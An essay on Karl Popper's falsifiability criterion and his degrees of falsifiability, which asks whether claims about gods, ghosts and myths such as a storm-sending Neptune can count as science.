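# Popper's degrees of falsifiability and the line between science and myth

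## The problem of demarcation and Popper's criterion

In the philosophy of science, demarcation means drawing the line between empirical science and everything else, including myth, metaphysics and pseudosciences such as astrology. The Viennese philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave the best-known account of where to draw it. He held that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Stories about gods are a problem for this criterion, because a storyteller can describe a god's behaviour specifically enough to make the story falsifiable.

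### Einstein against Freud, Adler and Marx

Popper traced the problem to Vienna in 1919, the year he turned seventeen. In *Science* (1957), a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1953, he recalled growing uneasy that summer about three theories that his friends took for sciences: Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and the "individual psychology" of Alfred Adler, whom he had helped in his social work with working-class children. He worried that they seemed to fit whatever happened, not about their truth or their lack of mathematical exactness.

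Popper once described to Adler a case that did not seem especially Adlerian. Adler immediately explained it by feelings of inferiority, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. If Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of his theory and then counted it as support, the thousand cases showed only that he could apply the theory to them.

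Popper also imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Freud's theory, the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation, the redirecting of a drive into something admirable. On Adler's, both men feel inferior, and each needs to prove that he dares to do what he does. Popper supplied these explanations himself, so the example shows at most how easily a critic can stretch the theories to fit. He makes a stronger case in a footnote to the lecture, where he argues that an observation can support a theory only if its holders have agreed beforehand which observations would count against it. He doubted that analysts had ever discussed what a patient might do that would refute psychoanalysis itself rather than one diagnosis.

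Einstein's theory of gravitation looked quite different to Popper. It implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly shifted away from it. Daylight normally hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a total eclipse and again at night, then compare the distances between them on the two plates. British expeditions did this in May 1919 and found the shift. The prediction impressed Popper because it was risky. Its failure would have refuted the theory, and most people before Einstein would have expected it to fail. Popper added that one can derive about half the effect from the older physics by treating light as a stream of projectiles, so part of the risk lay in the size of the shift. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he gave still more weight to Einstein's attitude. Einstein had written that general relativity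 would be "untenable" if a certain reddening of light by gravity did not exist.

Marxism failed in another way. Popper thought that Marx had made testable predictions. In Marx's theory, a revolution changes the means of production first, then political power and ideas. In Russia, as Popper read the events, political power changed first and the new rulers then remade the economy from above. Marx's followers reinterpreted the theory to fit these events. So a theory may be compatible with everything from the start, as Popper thought psychoanalysis was, or its defenders may make it so after a prediction fails.

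These accounts are Popper's recollections, written more than thirty years after the events, and they may be tidier than the events were. The argument does not depend on them. In *Unended Quest*, Popper wrote that he first wanted to separate science from pseudoscience and only later extended the criterion to metaphysics. This matters for gods because he designed the criterion with people in mind who claimed the authority of science, and someone who tells a myth need not claim that authority.

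### What a theory forbids

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, a translation of his 1934 German book, Popper (1959) stated the criterion more exactly by treating it as a relation between two kinds of sentence.

A universal statement, in the strict sense Popper required of natural laws, applies to all places and times and names no individual. The stock example, "All swans are white", is equivalent to the prohibition "There are no non-white swans". Popper rewrote the law of the conservation of energy in the same way, as "There is no perpetual motion machine". This is why he remarked that the more a law prohibits, the more it says.

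A basic statement says that an observable event occurs at a particular place and time. Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, gave the example that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten, a park in Vienna, between ten and eleven in the morning on 16 May 1934. He noted that this statement is false, but a basic statement only has to describe something that could happen and that someone could observe if it did. Because the statement contradicts "All swans are white", it is a potential falsifier of that theory, meaning a basic statement that the theory forbids. Anyone who accepts the statement must reject the theory. A theory is falsifiable if it has at least one potential falsifier. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has no potential falsifiers, and Popper did not count it as empirical.

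The swans also show why refutation and proof are not mirror images. Call the theory *t*, and let *r* be the statement that there is a swan at a certain place *k*. From *t* and *r* together it follows that the swan at *k* is white; call this prediction *p*. The argument then runs:

1. If *t* and *r* are both true, *p* is true.
2. Observers find that *r* is true and *p* is false: there is a swan at *k*, and it is black.
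3. Therefore *t* is false.

A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, by the ordinary deduction that logicians call *modus tollens*. Observing white swans, however many, can't prove the claim, because there could be a black one in the next pond, and nobody can search all of space and time to make sure that there is none.

Popper asked which cases should count if the thousand swans do. Without *r*, the theory implies only that if there is a swan in a given place, it is white. That conditional is true wherever there is no swan, which is almost everywhere. If every true conditional like this verified the theory, an empty car park would verify both "All swans are white" and "All swans are black". Someone who wants instances to carry weight therefore has to explain why some count more than others. Popper's explanation, as with the eclipse, is that instances count when they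 come from a test that the theory could have failed.

### Falsifiable and falsified

A theory is falsifiable if its logical form allows a basic statement to contradict it, and it is falsified once people accept such a statement. Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is both, and Popper cited it as a theory that remains an empirical hypothesis even though experiment has shown it to be false. The equivalence of inertial and gravitational mass, on which Einstein built, is falsifiable but has survived every attempt to falsify it.

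The second notion is much messier than the first. Popper required an effect that others can reproduce, not a single stray report, before a theory counts as falsified. Even a reproducible effect does not force anyone to reject the theory. When Ernest Rutherford's students fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf, roughly one in twenty thousand bounced back. This was nearly incredible, though not logically impossible, if J. J. Thomson's model, with its positive charge spread evenly through the atom, was right. Rutherford and his colleagues decided to treat the model as falsified because they judged that physics needed a better one. Popper conceded from the beginning that a determined defender can always save a theory, for instance by declaring that a black bird cannot be a swan because whiteness belongs to the essence of swans. This leaves the logical definition intact, although critics have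 often presented it as a discovery that refutes the criterion. It does show that the definition is not enough by itself. Popper added rules for investigators, including one that anyone who claims a theory is scientific should be able to describe some observations that would make them give it up.

### A line inside meaningful language

While Popper was working out his criterion, the Vienna Circle, a group in the same city whose members included Moritz Schlick and Rudolf Carnap, was drawing a different line, between meaningful and meaningless sentences. The Circle held that a sentence is meaningless if nobody could verify it even in principle. In *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language*, Carnap (1932) imagined a man who insists that some things are "teavy" and others are not, but who can give no sign by which to tell them apart. The man may associate feelings or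 images with his word, but it has no meaning, and Carnap thought that the sentences of metaphysics were in the same position. He wrote that "no god and no devil can give us metaphysical knowledge", because there was no question for them to answer.

Carnap wrote that the statements in fairy tales conflict with experience but not with logic, so they are "perfectly meaningful, although false". A tale about a sea god who sinks ships would then count as meaningful under the Vienna Circle's test, just as a mistaken theory in chemistry would. The test therefore could not separate that sort of myth from science.

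Popper attacked the verifiability criterion for a different reason. Natural laws are universal statements, which observation cannot verify, so a strict verifiability test excludes physics along with metaphysics. Schlick had accepted something close to this, saying that laws are not genuine statements but prescriptions for forming statements. Popper took this consequence as a sign that the test was wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds the now familiar objection that nobody can verify the criterion itself, so it is meaningless by its own standard. The Vienna Circle's members later gave up the strict version.

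Popper spent decades denying that he was offering falsifiability as a replacement test of meaning, as many readers assumed. He wrote that his line of demarcation runs "inside meaningful language, not around it". There is a good logical reason to believe him, since the negation of a meaningful sentence must also be meaningful. The negation of "All swans are white" is "Somewhere, at some time, there is a swan that is not white", which no observation could contradict. If falsifiability were a test of meaning, the first sentence would be meaningful and its negation meaningless. As a test of what belongs to empirical science, falsifiability can admit the first and exclude the second without absurdity.

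In Popper's view, the positivists also believed they had found a division in the nature of things, whereas he offered his own criterion as a proposal for a convention, to be judged by its usefulness to people who share his aims. If the convention admits something that nobody wants to call science, a critic can therefore object that the proposal is incomplete, but not that Popper got a fact wrong.

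### Myth, and four claims about gods

"Myth" here means a story, true or not, that explains natural events by the acts of persons such as gods or ghosts. Popper used the word more loosely. In *Science* he compared Freud's ego, super-ego and id with Homer's stories from Olympus because both describe some facts "in the manner of myths" and suggest interesting psychology in an untestable form.

Popper did not dismiss myths. He thought that nearly all scientific theories began as myths, and that a myth can contain an important anticipation of a later theory. He cited the Greek philosophers Empedocles, whom he saw as a forerunner of the theory of evolution by trial and error, and Parmenides, whose unchanging universe he likened to Einstein's four-dimensional one. He also traced Newton's explanation of the tides by the moon to astrological lore, and suggested that Galileo rejected a lunar theory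 of the tides partly because of its astrological origins. Under Popper's criterion, a theory can therefore be scientific even if it is about gods or began as a story about them.

Popper expected his criterion to separate science from myth. In a 1974 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he distinguished two kinds of boldness. The first is making surprising claims about how the world really is. Myths share this kind, since accounts of creation are as surprising as anything in Copernicus. The second is risking refutation. He thought this second kind, together with a "readiness to look for tests and refutations", set science apart, "especially from pre-scientific myths and metaphysics". The risk lies in the theory itself, whereas the readiness lies in what people do with it, and it is not obvious how much each contributes to the distinction.

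Four claims will serve as test cases throughout:

- The bare god claim is "A god exists."
- The after-the-event god is "The sea is rough because Neptune is angry", where the rough sea is the only evidence of the anger; it comes from a short dialogue in which Popper illustrated a worthless explanation.
- The rule-bound god is "Neptune sends a storm on every ship that sails without a sacrifice."
- The added god is "Newton's laws hold, and a god wills them to hold."

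The rule-bound god is a hard case for Popper's criterion. If Neptune is said to send a storm against every ship that sails without a sacrifice, one such ship reaching the next port in calm weather would refute the claim. The crew could report the calm voyage, and people at both ports could check the report. The claim forbids an observable event, as "All swans are white" does, and more plainly than anything Popper found in Freud or Adler. Popper also held that falsifiability comes in degrees, but the claim passes the yes-or-no test described so far, which raises the question of whether it is science.

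## Which claims about gods and ghosts can be refuted

The claim about the rule-bound god passes the yes-or-no test because of its logical form. "Ghosts exist" has a different form. It is a purely existential statement, which means it claims that something exists without limiting where or when. If an investigator spends midnight in an attic and reports no ghost, the claim could still be true, because the ghost may have been in the cellar or may appear at some later time. A thousand more reports from other attics would not refute it either, since each covers one place at one time.

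Nobody can search all of space and time for a ghost or a black swan. Popper (1962) argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* that even an unsuccessful search of the entire universe would not refute the claim that there is a pearl ten times larger than the next largest pearl, because the pearl might always be somewhere people were not looking at the time.

A single observed ghost would verify "Ghosts exist" and refute "There are no ghosts", but no observation could refute the first claim or verify the second. "There are no ghosts" has the same form as "There is no perpetual motion machine". Popper's criterion therefore counts it as empirical and "Ghosts exist" as metaphysical, though this does not settle which is true. This classification assumes that people can recognise a ghost. Popper required a basic statement to describe something that any suitably placed observer could check, such as the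 position or movement of a physical body. A white figure walking through a locked door would meet that requirement. If ghosts by definition leave no trace, no observation could contradict either claim.

One sighting would hardly be enough in practice. If an effect appeared in a laboratory for a while, then vanished, and the physicist could not tell anyone how to reproduce it, Popper called it an "occult effect". He thought no serious physicist would publish it as a discovery. Similarly, he thought scientists could suspend judgement on reports of sea-serpents without calling the witnesses liars, and treat the reports as a problem that may be worth investigating.

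### A god built from physical predicates

"A god exists" has the same form as "Ghosts exist", but someone might suspect that the trouble lies in the word "god". Popper addressed this suspicion in an essay on Carnap written in 1955. By then Carnap had given up strict verifiability and hoped instead to construct a language for science that admitted only sentences with some connection to possible observations, which would exclude most of what metaphysicians write. Popper replied that any language in which a law can be stated must also allow the law's negation, which is an existential statement. As an extreme example he took what he called the "arch-metaphysical assertion": "There exists an omnipotent, omnipresent, and omniscient personal spirit." He showed how to write it in a language much like the ones Carnap had proposed.

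He began with four predicates:

- Pos(*a*, *b*): the thing *a* occupies a position that includes the region *b*.
- Put(*a*, *b*, *c*): *a* can put the thing *b* into position *c*.
- Utt(*a*, *b*): *a* makes the utterance *b*.
- Ask(*a*, *b*): someone asks *a* whether *b* is the case, perhaps with the help of a truth drug.

The divine attributes follow by definition, given here in the simpler version that Popper added in a footnote:

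1. *a* is omnipresent if Pos(*a*, *b*) holds for every region *b*.
2. *a* is omnipotent if Put(*a*, *b*, *c*) holds for every thing *b* and every position *c*.
3. If someone asks *a* whether *b*, then *a* thinks *b* if and only if *a* utters *b*.
4. *a* is a thinking person if there is something that *a* thinks, and a spirit if *a* is a thinking person located either nowhere or everywhere.
5. *a* knows *b* if *a* thinks *b* and *b* is true, and *a* is omniscient if *a* knows every truth.

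The assertion is that at least one *a* is everywhere, can put anything anywhere, and thinks everything that is true and nothing else. Popper added that nobody else knows everything this person thinks. He did not identify the person with the God of Christianity, because he thought "morally good" was difficult to define in physical terms.

The third definition uses a method that Carnap himself had recommended, though it may look like a trick. It explains thinking by what someone would say under questioning, just as Carnap explained "soluble" by what happens when someone puts a thing in water.

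No basic statement contradicts the finished sentence. The definitions do not make the spirit visible or say that it pushes other things aside, so an apparently empty box is no evidence against its being everywhere. Omnipotence is an ability, so a stone that stays where it is shows only that nobody moved it. Catching a candidate for the spirit in a mistake would rule out only that candidate. Popper could imagine experiments that would support the assertion, in which seers like the Swedish mystic Emanuel Swedenborg predict the future correctly whenever they report, under truth drugs, that the spirit is inspiring them. But he could imagine no way of finding out that the assertion is false, if it is false. He therefore placed it outside science, while insisting that its meaning was perfectly clear.

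### Is the assertion simply false?

Popper's positivist friends replied that the sentence was well formed, and so both meaningful and scientific, but false, or at least disconfirmed by experience. They were treating the claim about God as Carnap had treated fairy tales in 1932, as meaningful but false. Many atheists would probably say the same.

Popper asked how anyone could defend this verdict, given that no experience conflicts with the sentence. He then turned to Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which uses probability to measure how far evidence confirms a hypothesis. Popper shortened the sentence to (∃*x*)*G*(*x*), "something has the properties of God", and argued that its probability in Carnap's system is 1.

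The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simple case. Suppose that a universe contains *n* things, and that each independently has the same small probability *p* of having the property *G*. The probability that none of them has it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a million and there are ten million things, the existential statement's probability is about 0.99995, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows. No evidence can lower a hypothesis's probability from 1 unless the evidence itself had probability zero. A natural law requires all *n* things to comply, so if each does so with a probability *q* below 1, the law's probability is *q*^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. By this measure, the god is better confirmed than any theory in physics. Popper intended this result as an objection to the measure, not as a reason to believe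 in the god.

His answer needs several assumptions, and they are not equally safe.

The argument requires a universe that is infinite, or so large that the difference does not matter. It also requires that the probabilities come from logic alone, before any evidence, and that one thing's properties do not make another's more or less likely. Popper defended this independence on the ground that any connection between the things would be a hypothesis about the world, which pure logic cannot supply. He also showed that the result for laws holds without it. Following the French mathematician Laplace, one can treat every possible proportion of things with a property, from none of the *n* to all of them, as equally probable. "Nothing has the property *G*" then has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1), which still approaches zero as *n* grows. The argument does not apply to an atheist who starts by giving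 "There are no gods" a probability of one half, but that atheist has to admit that the half did not come from logic.

The comparison with physics also assumes that Carnap used the same measure for laws, which he did not always do. That measure gave laws a value of zero, which he found unacceptable, so he added a second one based on how well the evidence supports a single further instance of the law. Popper objected that after 1,000 white swans and one black one, "All swans are white" would still score close to 1 on the second measure, although the black swan has refuted it.

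The weakest assumption is that being God, *G*, is a single property that each thing has some fixed chance of possessing. Under Popper's definitions, an omnipresent thing must occupy every region, and "*a* occupies every region" is a universal statement with the same vanishing probability as a law. Suppose there are ten things and ten regions, and each thing has an even chance of occupying each region. Any one thing then has 1 chance in 1,024 of being in all ten regions, and the chance that at least one of the ten things is everywhere is below 1 per cent. With twenty things and twenty regions, that chance falls to about 1 in 50,000, and in an infinite universe it is zero. So if Popper's reasoning about laws is also applied to the god he constructed, the god's probability is 0 instead of 1. Popper did say that his proof assumed *G* to be "an empirical predicate", but that phrase doesn't make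 clear how much the proof depends on the assumption.

This damages his retort to the positivists more than his classification. The assertion is untestable because no basic statement contradicts it, whatever its probability.

### Latin verses that summon the Devil

Popper had another example that avoids the difficulty with *G* and doesn't involve omniscience. It claims that among all possible sequences of Latin elegiac couplets, there is one that makes the Devil appear immediately if someone pronounces it in the right manner at a certain time and place. By "the Devil" he meant a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof. Observers could see such a creature, so a successful recitation would verify the claim. A failed one would show only that those verses, pronounced in that way, did not work at that time and place. The probability argument is also stronger here, because there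 are endlessly many combinations of verses, manner and occasion, each may have its own tiny chance of working, and only one has to work.

The positivists again called the statement empirical but false. Popper agreed that it was false but called it metaphysical. He conceded that he could easily have widened his criterion to admit statements that observation could verify, including this one. He declined because rejecting the spell would then require empirical grounds, and he thought there were none. Calling the statement metaphysical left him free to reject it on other grounds.

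Those other grounds look rather empirical at first. Popper discussed them for a similar claim, that some Latin formula cures all diseases if pronounced in the proper ritual manner. He admitted that nobody could prove this false, but wrote that "everything we know about diseases tells against its being true". *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* offers a way to reconcile the two remarks. Popper wrote there that a universal statement can contradict an existential statement, although no report of an observed event can. A general theory of how diseases arise may rule out a formula that cures them all, so anyone who accepts the theory must reject the formula. The rejection is then only as secure as the theory. By contrast, the alchemists' failure to find the philosopher's stone in almost two thousand years of searching proves nothing by itself.

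### Adding a place, a time and an effect

Small changes of wording can make an untestable claim testable. Popper counted "There exists a sea-serpent" as metaphysical and "There is a sea-serpent now on view in the British Museum" as easily testable. His claim about a giant pearl also becomes testable when it is reworded to place the pearl in a particular box at a particular moment.

A visitor to the museum can see a stuffed sea-serpent, but a ghost may be invisible, so a claim about a ghost may also have to predict an observable effect. "There is an invisible ghost in this room at midnight" specifies the place and time exactly but gives an observer nothing to check. Anyone can test the claim "At midnight the ghost in this room lowers the thermometer by five degrees" by hanging a thermometer on the wall and reading it shortly before and after midnight. If the reading does not change, the claim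 is false.

The effect also solves a technical problem. Basic statements have to report that something is there or is happening, so "No ghost came" does not qualify. Popper used the example of a pointer on an instrument to show how a basic statement can still include an absence. "There is a pointer here" and "No pointer here is moving" together amount to "There is a pointer at rest here", which reports something observable. "There was a thermometer in this room at midnight, and its reading stayed the same" has this form and is a potential falsifier of the claim about the ghost.

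The claim that a ghost in the room will lower the temperature by five degrees is refuted if the thermometer stays steady, but there could still be a ghost that has no effect on temperature. A fall of five degrees would not show whether a ghost or a draught caused it. The claim is refutable because it predicts a thermometer reading, and it would be just as refutable if it named a draught as the cause.

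The claim about a rule-bound god is also falsifiable, because it rules out certain calm voyages. Using the proper name "Neptune" does not change this, since "It will rain here tomorrow" also refers to a particular place and is falsifiable. The claim that Newton's laws hold and that a god wills them to is falsifiable too, because any observation that contradicts the laws contradicts the whole claim. "Ghosts exist" and "There exists a perpetual motion machine" are both unfalsifiable. The criterion sorts sentences by their logical form, not by whether they concern gods, ghosts or swans.

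Some readers of Popper think his criterion admits far too much. In *What does Popper's falsifiability criterion achieve?*, a post on a blog about critical rationalism, Matt quoted a reader named Michael Kennedy, who objected that any prophecy, such as "The world will end tomorrow", would count as scientific. Kennedy concluded that falsifiability is only a necessary condition for science, and that it actually separates the empirical from the non-empirical. Another reader, Lee Kelly, answered that the criterion does admit some silly and false claims, but that it "could hardly be otherwise", since Popper meant it to classify statements and had other rules for good scientific practice. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it concedes that claims made by a prophet or a priest of Neptune can satisfy it. Anyone who wants to keep the priest out of science will therefore need Popper's other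 rules, or something besides them.

### The element between nitrogen and oxygen

A criterion that ignores subject matter can also exclude claims that scientists take seriously. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, gives the example of an undiscovered chemical element between nitrogen and oxygen, which are neighbours in the periodic table. To be certain that there is no such element, chemists would have to search everywhere and for all time, so the claim that it exists is unfalsifiable. Yet the idea was not preposterous, and Norton objects to dismissing it along with the spirits of nineteenth-century seances. Atomic physics and quantum theory later established a complete list of the possible elements, with none between nitrogen and oxygen. Norton argues that this evidence rules out a claim that strict deductive refutation cannot. He wants to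 drop falsifiability as a criterion and judge all scientific proposals by the strength of the evidence for them.

Popper had considered much the same objection in 1934. He granted that physics contains existential statements, since the periodic system implies that there are elements with certain atomic numbers. His example was hafnium, element 72. As he told it, every attempt to find the element failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which gave investigators much more definite information than "Element 72 exists". In a later footnote, Popper explained that his verdict applies only to an existential statement in isolation. Combined with other statements, it may add to what the whole system forbids, and that system is then scientific.

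This largely answers Norton. Taken alone, the sentence about the missing element is no more testable than "Ghosts exist". Chemists could take it more seriously because they had testable theories about what elements are like and how they combine. Popper can also accept that atomic theory rules the element out, because a universal theory can contradict an existential statement, just as a theory of disease can contradict the claim about the Latin cure. He and Norton still disagree about whether evidence gives positive grounds for believing atomic theory, but that dispute is about induction, and the missing element does not decide it.

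But a believer can make the same move as the chemist. "There is a god who sends storms" follows from the rule-bound claim about Neptune, which is testable. Popper partly blocked this move by pointing out that a sentence can follow from a testable one without being testable itself. "Sea-serpents exist" follows from the claim that the British Museum has one on display, yet it is untestable on its own. However, in his footnote he allows an existential statement into science as part of a larger system if it adds to what the system forbids. Whether a god can enter science as hafnium did therefore depends on whether adding the god makes a theory forbid more.

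## Comparing theories by what they forbid

Judging whether an added god makes a theory forbid more requires a way to compare how much two theories forbid, which Popper worked out in chapter 6 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He pictured all possible observable events as a circle, and the events that a theory forbids as a slice of it. If the slice is wider, more possible observations could refute the theory, and Popper called it falsifiable in a higher degree. Such a theory also contains more information about the world. For example, "Tomorrow will be dry" forbids rain in the morning and in the afternoon, whereas "Tomorrow morning will be dry" forbids only morning rain.

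Popper thought science should seek theories that forbid as many events as possible. An ideal theory would permit so few events that forbidding any more would make it false.

### Why counting falsifiers fails

Counting a theory's potential falsifiers does not measure how much it forbids, because a theory that forbids anything forbids infinitely many things. As Popper pointed out, a forbidden event combined with any other event is also a forbidden event. For example, "All swans are white" forbids a black swan in the Volksgarten on a certain morning, and also a black swan there in the rain or while a tram passes. In *Four Central Issues in Popper's Theory of Science*, a defence of Popper against his critics, Garcia-Duque (2002) adds that anyone could artificially lengthen the list by adding further events, without making the theory any easier to refute.

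When two theories each have infinitely many potential falsifiers, comparing the sizes of those collections cannot show which theory forbids more. Mathematicians compare infinite collections by pairing off their members, and some are larger than others by this method. For example, there are more points on a line than whole numbers. But potential falsifiers are sentences, and one can put all the sentences of a language in a single numbered list, so any infinite collection of them is exactly as large as the collection of whole numbers.

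Popper saw two other ways to give "more" and "fewer" a meaning. One, which he called dimension, depends on how many simple observations it takes to refute a theory. The other depends on whether one theory's potential falsifiers include all of another's.

### The subclass definition

A statement *x* is more falsifiable than a statement *y* if and only if *y*'s potential falsifiers are a proper subclass of *x*'s. In other words, *x* forbids every basic statement that *y* forbids, and some that *y* permits. Popper wrote this as Fsb(*x*) > Fsb(*y*). If the two classes are identical, the statements are equally falsifiable. If each statement forbids something that the other permits, their degrees are non-comparable.

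"All birds are white" is more falsifiable than "All swans are white". A black swan would refute both, but a black raven would refute only the claim about birds. This comparison does not require counting possible refutations, because anything that refutes the claim about swans also refutes the claim about birds. By contrast, "All swans are white" and "All ravens are black" cannot be compared this way, because a black swan would refute only the first and a white raven only the second.

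At the bottom of the order are statements with no potential falsifiers, to which Popper assigned degree zero. They include tautologies, such as "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", and also metaphysical statements, such as "A god exists". At the top are self-contradictions. "It will rain and not rain here tomorrow" forbids every possible outcome, and Popper gave it degree 1, though he said that the choice of number was arbitrary. An empirical statement has to lie strictly between these limits:

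0 < Fsb(*e*) < 1.

It must forbid something, and it must also leave at least one possibility open.

Garcia-Duque draws the degrees as points on a line from 0 to 1. This is convenient but a little misleading, since Popper denied that all statements could be arranged on one scale. He compared the order to a lattice, in which many paths lead from contradiction down to tautology and some of them cross. One can number the statements along any single path, but numbering them all would rank pairs that have no order. Popper gave the example "All adult men are more than two feet high". Any figure for how much this forbids would depend on how one measures the range of possible heights, which logic cannot determine.

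### Four laws about orbits

Popper illustrated the definition with four conceivable laws about bodies that move in closed orbits:

- *p*: Every heavenly body's orbit is a circle.
- *q*: Every planet's orbit is a circle.
- *r*: Every heavenly body's orbit is an ellipse.
- *s*: Every planet's orbit is an ellipse.

Planets are only some of the heavenly bodies, and a circle is a special kind of ellipse. The law *p* therefore implies the other three, and *q* and *r* each imply *s*, the weakest. Going from *p* to *q* lowers what Popper called the universality of the law, because *q* covers fewer bodies. Going from *p* to *r* lowers its precision, because *r* permits more shapes.

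In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that Mars moves in an ellipse that is not a circle. This refutes *p* and *q* but not *r* or *s*. Suppose instead that astronomers had found that all the planets move in circles but that some comet has an egg-shaped orbit. This would refute *p* and *r* but not *q* or *s*. Every observation that refutes any of the laws refutes *p*, so *p* is the most falsifiable of them, and *s* is the least. But *q* and *r* are non-comparable, because the orbit of Mars refutes only *q* and the comet's orbit would refute only *r*. *q* is more precise and *r* is more universal, and the definition gives no way to weigh precision against universality.

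In practice, refuting a law also takes precise enough instruments. The longest diameter of the Earth's orbit exceeds the shortest by only about 0.014 per cent, so an astronomer with crude measurements could easily take the orbit for a circle. Popper noted that every measurement has some uncertainty, and that if two theories' predictions differ by less than this, no experiment can decide between them until the measurements improve. He concluded that anyone who wants highly testable theories should also want the most precise measurements possible.

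To compare the universality and precision of laws, Popper rewrote them as conditionals, such as "If anything is the orbit of a planet, it is an ellipse". A law is more universal when its if-part covers more cases, and more precise when its then-part permits fewer results. The claim about the rule-bound god becomes "If a ship sails without a sacrifice, Neptune sends a storm on it." A storyteller can make it more universal by including rafts and rowing boats, and more precise by adding that the storm breaks within an hour of departure. A raft that crosses in calm weather without a sacrifice would then refute the story, and so would a ship that sails at dawn without one and meets its storm in the evening. Under this definition, a storyteller can raise a myth's degree of falsifiability just as an astronomer can raise a law's.

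### Content and logical probability

A theory's empirical content is the class of its potential falsifiers, so a more falsifiable theory has more empirical content. Popper distinguished this from logical content, which is the class of a statement's non-tautological consequences. Both kinds of content put purely empirical statements in the same order, so one can usually compare degrees of falsifiability by checking which statement implies the other. The two orders can differ when metaphysical statements are included. "A god exists" has logical content because it implies other statements, such as "A god or a demon exists". But it has no empirical content, and adding it to a testable theory need not increase what that theory forbids.

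Judged by logical form alone, a statement that forbids more is also less likely to be true. If all heavenly bodies move in circles, then all planets do, but the planets could move in circles even if a comet did not. The law about planets can therefore be true in more ways. Popper called this kind of likelihood logical probability and distinguished it from the probabilities used in statistics and games of chance. It rises as falsifiability falls, and reaches 1 when falsifiability reaches zero. By this rule, "A god exists", which cannot be falsified, should have a logical probability of 1, the value Popper defended for his omnipresent spirit. That value is doubtful, so the inverse relation is safer when limited to empirical statements that the subclass definition can compare.

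A theory that says more is less probable, so someone who wants a theory that is probably true should choose one that says as little as possible. Popper preferred theories that say more. In the essay on Carnap in *Conjectures and Refutations*, he argued that a more daring theory, though less probable, permits more severe tests, and that passing them confirms it better than passing easy tests could. He used "confirm" to mean that the theory has stood up well to attempts to refute it, not that it has become probable.

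Popper proposed measuring a theory's content as 1 minus its probability, but this does not solve the problem of non-comparable pairs. Worrall (2003) points out in *Adhocness and Content-Increase* that Popper also held that every universal law has a probability of zero. All universal theories then have a content of exactly 1, so the measure cannot distinguish Newton's theory from "All swans are white".

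### Two ships in a bay

To see how the definition applies to claims about gods, suppose two ships cross a bay on the same day. The crew of the pious ship has sacrificed to Neptune and the crew of the careless ship has not. A storm may strike neither ship, only the pious ship, only the careless ship, or both.

Consider three claims about Neptune and one weather forecast:

| Claim | Neither ship | Pious ship only | Careless ship only | Both ships |
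|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune sends storms when he is angry | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Neptune sends a storm on every ship that sails without a sacrifice | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| The same, and he strikes no other ship | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| A storm will cover the whole bay | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

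The claim that Neptune sends storms when he is angry forbids nothing, because the storms are the only evidence of his anger. If a careless ship and a pious ship both cross a bay safely, a believer can say he was not angry. The claim that Neptune always strikes the careless ship forbids the two outcomes in which it escapes. Adding that he strikes no other ship forbids a third outcome, in which the storm hits both. This version allows only one outcome, so for these two ships it comes as close to Popper's ideal as a consistent claim can.

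The definition ranks these three claims in the order they appear, with bolder claims ranking higher. This seems reasonable, because a sailor testing the priests' claims could learn nothing from a storm about whether the god is merely angry, and would learn the most by checking the strict version.

The forecast also forbids three outcomes. It forbids everything the rule-bound god forbids, plus a storm on the careless ship alone, so it is more falsifiable. A priest can remove this advantage by adding the extra clause. The strict version that results forbids a storm on both ships, which the forecast permits, but still permits a storm on the careless ship alone. Neither class of forbidden outcomes includes the other, so the forecast and the strict version are non-comparable.

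The strict Neptune claim and the forecast each forbid three outcomes out of four, but this tie depends on how the table divides up the possibilities. If the table distinguished a storm that hits both ships at once from one that hits them in turn, the Neptune claim would forbid four outcomes out of five and the forecast only three. If it instead distinguished a daytime storm on the careless ship from a night-time one, the forecast would forbid four and the Neptune claim three. However finely one divides the outcomes, the strict claim still forbids everything that the claim about a rule-bound god forbids, and more, so this subclass relation does not depend on how the table is drawn.

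The definition can therefore rank myths about gods against one another and place a vague myth below a definite weather forecast, but it does not place the forecast above an equally definite myth.

### What Popper wanted the degrees to do

Popper opened chapter 6 by saying that degrees of testability matter for "the selection of theories". At the end of chapter 5, he had said that scientists should prefer the theory that best holds its own in competition, meaning one that has survived the severest tests so far and is also testable in the most rigorous way. Degrees of testability make the second condition more precise. Scientists also look for more universal laws and more precise predictions, and they try to explain every law by deducing it from a more general one. Popper argued that these aims all follow from a single rule, to prefer theories that can be most severely tested.

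Comparing theories in this way does not separate science from non-science. Popper said that his comparison was independent of whether anyone can distinguish falsifiable from non-falsifiable theories in an absolute sense. A person could use it to choose between two theories in physics without asking what makes physics a science.

Popper connected degrees of falsifiability with demarcation in *Conjectures and Refutations*. He wrote that a theory that predicts exactly how magnetic fields of different strengths split the lines in an atom's spectrum takes a greater risk than one that predicts only that a magnetic field affects the emission of light. He concluded that nobody could draw a perfectly sharp line around science, and that his criterion "will itself have degrees". In his view, some theories are easy to test, some are barely testable and some are not testable at all, and only the last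 kind is of no interest to empirical scientists.

Popper did not aim this remark at predictive theories about gods. His examples in the two chapters are orbits and spectral lines, and the god he constructed in the essay on Carnap gives rise to no predictions, so its degree of falsifiability is zero. Readers who use the degrees to exclude a rule-bound Neptune from science are applying them to a problem he was not trying to solve in either place.

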